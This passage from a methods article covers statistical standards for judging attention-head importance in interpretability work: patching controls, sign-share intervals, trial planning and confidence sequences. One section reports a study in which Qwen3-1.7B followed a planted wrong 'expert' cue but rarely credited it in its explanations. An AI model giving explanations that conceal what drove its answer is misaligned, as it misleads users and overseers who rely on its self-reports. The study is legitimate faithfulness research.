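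It would also miss the saturated head. The gradient is constant around the corrupted activation, so the curvature and the reliability score are both zero, and the one-step correction changes nothing. The five-step version does better because some of its steps start where the later component responds. In trial 1, the gradients at the five starting points are −0.2, −0.2, 2.8, 2.8 and −0.2. Their sum times the step size of 0.6 is +3.0, which is too high but has the right sign.

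### When the estimate picks the right heads

Attribution patching can also be accurate enough for its purpose. In the Llama-3.1-70B comparison from the first section, its scores correlated at 0.983 with those from full patching, although the rankings correlated at only 0.60. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used the same trials for both methods, so differences in prompts could not affect the result. In each trial, the model had to complete an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA. The two methods' top-20 lists shared 19 heads, their top-50 lists shared 45, and their top-150 lists overlapped by 91%.

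The two correlations are compatible because a few heads with large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, while a rank correlation gives all of the model's 5,120 heads equal weight. If most heads have effects near zero, tiny errors will reorder them. The estimates were therefore good for choosing the most important heads in this model, but the ranks of weak heads are unreliable. The paper warns that validation on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in the other 16 models it studies.

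An estimated list that closely matches the true one can still omit an important head. On IOI in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang also found that the estimated and true top-20 lists shared 19 heads. The estimated list omitted head 11 in layer 4, which earlier research had identified as part of the circuit. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, even though the ranking used 50 prompts. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

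### Patching the selected components directly

The simplest check is to run activation patching on the components that attribution patching selects. This rules out the gradient approximation as the source of a high score. In the saturated example, a single direct patch would reveal the wrong sign. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a researcher can often patch all of them and skip the approximation. Patching every neuron in a large model isn't feasible. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

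Patching only the selected components removes false positives but cannot find false negatives. A researcher who checked only the 20 components with the largest estimated effects in GPT-2 would not have tested head 11 in layer 4. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components together to bound how large an effect such a search could have missed. For each unselected component, they compare the average effect of subsets with and without it. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect outside the selection, provided that the components' effects roughly add up.

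Direct patching also does not show why the component matters. It may carry the information the researcher has in mind or be necessary for almost any output.

### Comparing with random components

Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested for this second possibility in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a language model reuses the cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In Qwen3-1.7B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 68 percentage points, but fewer than 2% of the explanations attributed the answer to the cue.

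The cue might still influence the explanation internally. Eftekharizadeh measured how the cue changed the model's next-token probabilities in the explanation pass, the run in which the model begins its explanation, and ranked components by how much of that change they recovered. The top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. In an earlier analysis of the answer pass, which used a different cue, the ratio was 2.85 for the top 24 of 476 components.

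The result for the explanation pass then failed a test on a separate subset of items. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the ratio be at least 2 and that the cue's effect be at least twice its standard deviation. The values were 1.85 and 0.57.

The drop from 2.42 to 1.85 is weak evidence against the claim by itself, since the top 24 components still did better than the random ones. Some decline is normal when a researcher ranks components on one set of items and tests them on another. The value of 0.57 is more serious because, when an effect is this small relative to its spread, a ranking may reflect a few unusual items.

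Eftekharizadeh also rescored the answer pass over the whole sequence instead of at a single position. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. The apparent concentration therefore depended heavily on the output measure, even in the pass where the cue clearly changed the answer.

Matching the random components on layer and kind rules out the possibility that any components of that kind in those layers would do as well. But components that help produce any fluent text could still outperform the random sets without carrying information about the cue. A stricter control would match the random components on their effect in an unrelated task. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, since the explanation may depend on the cue in a way that these tests could not detect.

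Comparison with random components can also show that a seemingly important group is unimportant. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* identifies heads that attend to the one element of a pattern that occurs only once. Removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%, so the smaller drop is not good evidence that the selected heads contribute. Removing just the 125 heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing.

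### Changing the information but keeping the intervention

A patch can change the output simply because it inserts activations from another run. To test for this, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answer pass into the explanation pass, using donor prompts that contained either the original cue or a cue naming a different option. The output moved by 0.194 with the original cue and by 0.189 with the other, so the identity of the cue hardly mattered. Without this comparison, either result would have looked like evidence that the patch carried the cue into the explanation. The effect came from misaligned positions, which had placed activations for words in the cue onto other words.

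Researchers can apply the same idea to a learned direction, a pattern of activation fitted to predict some property, by shuffling the labels. They fit a new direction to the shuffled labels with the same procedure and intervene on it in the same way. If the new direction has the same effect, the original result doesn't depend on the property.

In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which options the cue named and removed them from the model's activations. This moved the explanation output by 0.28% of the change that a different cue would cause, with an interval from 0.22% to 0.35%. In all three random seeds, the effect was clearly larger than that of random directions with the same overall statistics as the activations. But directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it was not specific to the cue. Some of the rest may have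 been specific to the cue, because the original directions had a significantly larger effect than the shuffled ones in two of the three seeds.

The controls also have to change the activations about as much as the intervention does. In Llama-3.2-1B, one intervention passed every test Eftekharizadeh set. But it changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled control and twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect may just reflect the larger change.

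### Untrained models and circuits known in advance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

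An untrained model is a useful control. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, repeats the whole analysis, including the selection of components, and counts how many components pass. Heads in an untrained model also change its output, so their patching scores are real effects, and the scores may have the same sign on every prompt if the prompts share a template. If about as many components pass as in the trained model, passing is not evidence of anything the model learned.

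The control with untrained models needs several sets of random weights, since one set may be unusual. Scores divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs work poorly for this comparison, because an untrained model can't do the task, so the gap may be close to zero. If the trained model's scores clearly differ from those of untrained models, the architecture and the analysis procedure can't fully explain them. The component may still not be specific to the task, because training also produces components that help with almost every task.

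Researchers can check whether a method finds the right components by testing it on a circuit they already know. Zhang and Wang point to InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability methods. When researchers build the circuit into a model themselves, they can count both the components the method misses and those it wrongly includes. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 is a weaker standard because researchers found it partly through patching, so a new patching method may repeat its errors and so agree with it. Success on a constructed circuit shows that the method works under favourable conditions, but a large trained model may contain saturation, cancellation or redundancy that the constructed one lacks.

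## A decision rule that combines the three statistics

The studies described so far used different criteria for calling a component important, and none had a rule that covered both the size of an effect and how often it has the same sign. Two more studies are useful for how they report their results. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looked for attention heads that help a model answer questions about a fact hidden in a long text. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether a component's activation can carry an operation, such as addition, from one prompt into another.

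| Study | What varied | What the researchers resampled | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Training items | Single items | Whether an interval for the mean lay beyond a threshold |
| Méloux and colleagues | Training items | Single items, with a new circuit for each resample | No verdict on single edges, only the overlap of circuits |
| Mazaheri | Targets and their donors | Targets, each with a fixed donor | Corrected significance in each of four pairings |
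| Robbani | Pairs of groups, and questions | Signs of the pair averages | Corrected p-value over pairs |
| Gema and colleagues | Facts, text lengths and positions | Single trials | Rank of the pooled score |
| Quirke, later tests | Prompts | Nothing, for the exact interval | Whether the upper bound fell below a chosen effect |
| Asiaee | Prompt pairs | Nothing | Whether the lower bound reached a chosen value |

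Quirke and Asiaee compared their intervals with a stated effect size, which is more informative than comparing them with zero. Gema and colleagues describe how to report the share of trials in which a head's score is positive. None of the seven studies calculated how low the true share could be.

### The proposed rule

The rule below is a proposal based on these cases. It isn't an established standard, and its numbers are matters of judgement.

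Before collecting the scores that will decide the verdict:

1. Choose the resampling unit that matches the claim, and average all the scores from one unit, so that each unit counts as one trial.
2. Choose the output measure and the minimum effect δ.
3. Choose the required sign share, such as 75% or 80% of units.
4. Fix the number of units and any points at which to check the results early.

After collecting them:

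5. Compute a confidence interval for the mean, of a kind that suits the number of units.
6. Compute an exact binomial interval for the share of units whose score has the same sign as the mean.
7. Widen both intervals to allow for the number of components, K, by using a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/K instead of 0.95.
8. Find the verdict in the table below. If the same scores served to pick out the component, confirm the verdict on fresh trials. Then run the controls for bias.

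The output measure in step 2 should measure the behaviour the claim is about. Mazaheri patched the residual stream, the attention block and one head in layer 39, and measured both the lens reading and the model's answer. The three patches moved the lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. The residual stream patch made the model choose the predicted wrong answer in 29 of 80 pairs, while the attention block patch did so in one and the head patch in none. A minimum effect defined on the lens reading would have put all three in the same category.

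For step 5, the t interval is the safer default below about 50 units, because percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. At 50 units of normally distributed data, a 95% percentile interval has a false positive rate of about 6%, so the choice matters little. The choice matters again when the interval is corrected for many components. With K = 144, each end of the interval cuts off only 0.017% of the distribution, so only about two of 10,000 resampled means fall beyond each end. The researcher then needs either far more resamples or a t interval, though a t interval this wide depends more heavily on the assumption of normality.

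The most important verdict, that a component is consistent and large, needs no further correction for using two intervals. If the verdict is wrong, at least one of its two claims, about the component's size and its sign share, is false. The interval for that claim must have missed the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time if the interval is accurate.

The controls in step 8 should include a check that the patched model can still do the task. In another of Mazaheri's experiments, patching the residual stream significantly affected the answer at layers as high as 57. But by layer 48, accuracy had fallen from 0.92 to 0.19, so the patch was replacing most of the computation instead of changing one piece of information.

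### The verdicts

| Verdict | Interval for the mean | Interval for the sign share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and large | Entirely above δ or entirely below −δ | Entirely above the required share |
| Large but mixed in sign | Entirely above δ or entirely below −δ | Entirely below the required share |
| Consistent but negligible | Entirely between −δ and δ | Entirely above the required share |
| Negligible on average and mixed in sign | Entirely between −δ and δ | Entirely below the required share |
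| Undetermined | Any other result for either interval | |

Only a component that is both consistent and large counts as reliably active. One that is large but mixed in sign may still matter a great deal, and the next step is to look for a property of the prompts that predicts the sign. If the researcher can determine only the size or only the sign share from the data, they can report that result and leave the overall verdict undetermined.

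A component whose effect is negligible on average and mixed in sign across trials may be inactive, or it may have strong effects that cancel. Before calling it inactive, the researcher should also check that few trials have an effect larger than δ in either direction.

Under this rule, the head that scored +2.0 logits on four prompts and −0.05 on sixteen is undetermined when δ = 0.1, although its scores clearly have mixed signs. The head with five positive scores is undetermined when δ = 0.05.

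### Why "undetermined" does not mean "inactive"

An interval that includes zero may also include effects large enough to matter. Suppose a head has a true mean score of 0.10 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. With five trials, the 95% t interval excludes zero only 14% of the time. A researcher who called the head inactive whenever the interval included zero would be wrong in six experiments out of seven.

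In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true mean is at least δ away from zero, and the researcher has to reject it to call the effect negligible. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of whether the mean is below δ and one of whether it is above −δ, and both have to succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The proposed rule is slightly stricter because it uses a 95% interval for every verdict.

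Quirke used similar reasoning for a proportion. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Quirke found a direction in the activations that distinguished addition from subtraction inside the brackets of prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, and added it while the model generated an answer. If this direction determined the operation, the model should sometimes have given the answer for the other operation. It did so in 0 of 32 trials that tried to switch addition to subtraction, and 0 of 32 that tried the reverse.

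For zero successes in n trials, the exact 95% interval has an upper end of:

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With no successes in 32 trials, the upper confidence limit on the success rate is 0.109, well below the effect of 0.30 that Quirke had specified in advance. Eleven trials without a success would have been enough to exclude a rate of 0.30, but Quirke would have needed 36 to exclude 0.10.

The result excludes a large effect only for this intervention. In one of the two directions, the added activation hardly changed the model's output, so a failure there is weak evidence. Quirke also had no positive control showing that an intervention at this layer could ever change the operation. An equivalence test can show that a measured effect is small even when the intervention could not have revealed the effect.

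### Four components at 5, 20 and 100 trials

Suppose a researcher tests four components on independent prompt pairs, using normalised scores. The minimum effect is 0.05 and the required sign share is 75%. The correction for four components gives a confidence level of 98.75%. In the samples:

- Component A scores about 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.12.
- Component B scores 0.60 on 40% of prompts and −0.10 on the rest.
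- Component C scores about 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.001.
- Component D scores 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

We assume that these figures are the same in all three samples to isolate the effect of sample size. The intervals for the mean are t intervals.

| Component | Trials | Interval for the mean | Trials with the mean's sign | Interval for the sign share | Verdict |
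|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 5 | 36% to 100% | Undetermined |
| A | 20 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 20 | 78% to 100% | Consistent and large |
| A | 100 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 99 | 93% to 100% | Consistent and large |
| B | 5 | −0.56 to 0.92 | 2 | 3% to 91% | Undetermined |
| B | 20 | −0.04 to 0.40 | 8 | 15% to 69% | Undetermined |
| B | 100 | 0.09 to 0.27 | 40 | 28% to 53% | Large but mixed in sign |
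| C | 5 | 0.002 to 0.006 | 5 | 36% to 100% | Undetermined |
| C | 20 | 0.003 to 0.005 | 20 | 78% to 100% | Consistent but negligible |
| C | 100 | 0.0037 to 0.0043 | 100 | 95% to 100% | Consistent but negligible |
| D | 5 | −0.37 to 0.41 | 3 | 9% to 97% | Undetermined |
| D | 20 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 11 | 26% to 81% | Undetermined |
| D | 100 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 54 | 41% to 67% | Undetermined |

Five trials are too few to establish a sign share of 75%, even when all the signs agree. They are enough to show that A's mean is large and C's is negligible, because the scores for A and C vary little compared with their distance from the threshold.

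At 100 trials, the intervals for A, B and C all exclude zero. A researcher who checked only the intervals would call all three active, although B lowers the output on most prompts and C has almost no effect.

D is still undetermined at 100 trials because its interval contains 0.05. If its mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the researcher would need about 280 trials to show that the mean is negligible. 100 trials would have been enough with a minimum effect of 0.10, but the researcher can't raise the minimum effect after seeing the scores.

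### How many trials to plan

The required sign share usually sets the minimum number of trials. If all n signs agree, the lower end of the exact interval exceeds a share p when:

n > ln(0.025 / K) / ln(p)

| Lower bound on the share must exceed | 1 component | 4 components | 12 components | 144 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 75% | 13 | 18 | 22 | 31 |
| 80% | 17 | 23 | 28 | 39 |
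| 90% | 36 | 49 | 59 | 83 |

For a single component whose sign is the same in every trial, it takes at least 17 independent trials to support the claim that the true share of trials with that sign is above 80%, and at least 36 to support the claim that it is above 90%.

Planning for unanimity is optimistic, because if a component's true share is 95%, 17 trials all agree only 42% of the time. To support a share above 80%, a researcher needs 26 trials if one disagrees, 34 if two disagree and 41 if three disagree. With 41 trials, a component with a true share of 95% passes about 85% of the time, so 41 is a better target than 17.

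The interval for the mean has its own requirements. For an 80% chance of showing that a single component's mean exceeds δ, the approximate number of trials is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (σ / (μ − δ))²

Here μ is the expected true mean and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which the researcher can estimate from earlier trials. For an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible when the true mean is zero, the number is:

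n ≈ 10.5 × (σ / δ)²

With σ = 0.20 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 32 trials to show that a component with a mean of 0.15 exceeds the minimum, and about 168 to show that an inactive component is negligible. A study large enough to find active components may therefore be far too small to show that the others are negligible.

Choosing candidates first can save computation. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 39 prompt pairs takes 5,616 patched runs. A researcher who tests them on 20 pairs, keeps the best 12 and tests those on 28 new pairs needs 3,216. However, the first round may eliminate a component whose effect is real but weak.

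### Adding trials until the interval excludes zero

Adding more prompts when an interval only just includes zero, then testing again, raises the false positive rate. For a component with no effect and normally distributed scores, testing at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials gives a false positive about 14% of the time. The rate is about 8% with two equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten. With unlimited tests, the interval will eventually exclude zero for any component.

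If the researcher plans the looks at the data in advance, a stricter threshold controls the false positive rate. Testing at 1% on each of five looks keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, and a threshold of about 1.6% is enough if the looks are equally spaced. An ordinary confidence interval isn't suitable if the researcher wants to look whenever convenient.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

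Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), the method that Asiaee proposes, is designed for this situation. It assumes independent trials and scores between 0 and 1, but nothing about the shape of their distribution. Its simplest interval uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far the average of such scores can stray from the true mean:

s̄ ± √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. To get a half-width of ε, a researcher needs:

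n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

An interval of ±0.1 takes 185 trials, and one of ±0.05 takes 738. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads raises the first figure to 433. The width depends only on the number of trials, so scores that are nearly identical get the same interval as scores that vary between 0 and 1.

This basic interval is valid for one look at a number of trials fixed in advance. A confidence sequence instead provides an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. The researcher can stop at any point for any reason. Asiaee constructs one by giving the interval after trial n its own share of the permitted error:

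αₙ = 6α / (π²n²)

These shares add up to α, however long the experiment runs. Allowing for repeated looks at the data makes the interval wider. After 185 trials its half-width is 0.20 instead of 0.10, and reaching 0.10 takes 889 trials.

Betting confidence sequences need far fewer trials when the scores vary little. To test a candidate value m for the mean, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1. Before each trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ using only the earlier scores. A score of B then multiplies the capital by:

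1 + λ(B − m)

If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every value of m for which the capital has never reached 20.

Suppose every score is 0.97 and the researcher wants to exclude a mean of 0.90. With λ at 0.5, the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each trial multiplies the capital by 1.035. The capital passes 20 after 88 trials.

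Asiaee tested CIF on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, restoring the clean activations of all of a circuit's heads at once. The table gives the number of trials before the lower bound reached the target, with a maximum of 2,000:

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Trials for 0.90, Hoeffding | Trials for 0.90, betting | Trials for 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
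| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 trials, the interval's half-width was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with the betting method. The seven-head circuit needed 1,545 trials for the higher target because its estimated recovery was only 0.009 above that target.

Asiaee also tested the guarantee with frequent checks, using a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of 500 runs, the interval was checked after every ten trials, and the run stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The nominal 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

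With CIF, a researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Each score must then be weighted by the intervention's probability in the target population divided by its probability under the new sampling plan. In Asiaee's comparison, this didn't save trials on average. Showing that one simplified network was a poor match took a median of 88 trials with ordinary sampling and 118 when the sampling followed earlier failures. Certifying that another was a good match took a median of 1,217 trials with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the failure-guided kind. Each median comes from only five runs, so these figures are rough.

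The results depend on the chosen interventions, however many trials are run. One simplified network agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions.

In the proposed rule, a betting sequence can replace the t interval when the scores are bounded and the researcher wants to stop early. It also works for signs if positive trials score 1 and negative trials score 0. When all the signs agree, the betting sequence needs at least 32 trials to support a share above 80%, compared with 17 for an exact interval computed once.

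### What clipping does to the scores

Asiaee clips patching scores to the range from 0 to 1. This does little harm when a circuit recovers almost all of the clean output on every prompt, but it hides the negative effects of single components. With clipping, component B would score 0.60 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest, which raises its mean from 0.18 to 0.24.

Clipping also gives pure noise a positive mean. If a head has no effect and its scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ, the mean after clipping at zero is:

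σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

With σ = 0.10, an inactive head gets a clipped mean of 0.04. After 20 trials, this mean is typically about three standard errors above zero, so its bootstrap interval will usually exclude zero. The interval is a valid estimate of the clipped mean, but a clipped mean above zero is not evidence that the head contributes.

A better choice for single components is to limit the scores to the range from −1 to 1, then add 1 and divide by 2. A true score of zero becomes 0.5, and symmetric noise around it still averages 0.5. The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so a Hoeffding interval of ±0.1 on the original scale takes 738 trials instead of 185. Betting intervals need fewer trials when the scores vary little.

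### Two examples of published reporting

Gema and colleagues score each head by how strongly it writes the correct answer using the passage that contains the fact, minus the average for an equally long stretch of other text. They compute a 95% percentile interval for each score from 1,000 resamples of the trials. They keep negative scores, which belong to heads that write the answer mainly from elsewhere in the text.

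In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, one head has a pooled score of 3.8, an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 and a positive score in 188 of 200 trials. Another has a pooled score of 0.2, an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 and a sign consistency of 0.53. They describe the second head as not reliably active in retrieval, which is rightly a weaker claim than calling it inactive. Exact intervals for the share of positive trials are about 90% to 97% for the first head and 46% to 60% for the second. The second head's mean would be negligible if the minimum effect were set at 1.0, but undetermined if it were set at 0.3.

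In the experiments, Gema and colleagues chose heads by rank, without using the intervals. Removing the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000 on 800 new trials, while removing random heads changed it little. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but weaker evidence about each head, because only two of the ten highest-scoring heads were also among the ten with the largest activation patching effects.

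To classify heads using the intervals, a researcher would need to correct for multiple comparisons across the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B. For a claim about new facts, the researcher should also resample whole facts with all their trials, because the trials repeat each fact at ten positions in texts of ten lengths.

For the later experiments, Quirke reports exact binomial intervals and Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples. Both methods suit outcomes that either happen or don't. Quirke also applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each family of tests.

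The earlier experiments, which moved attention-head activations between prompts, have only point estimates and matched controls. Quirke acknowledges that their intervals and corrections are incomplete. In one of them, moving a Llama head's activation changed the log-probability of the other operation's answer by an average of +0.001, and Quirke describes the head as inert in this test. That average could come from almost no change on each of the 25 prompts or from large changes that cancel out. Without an interval, the proposed rule would leave this head undetermined.
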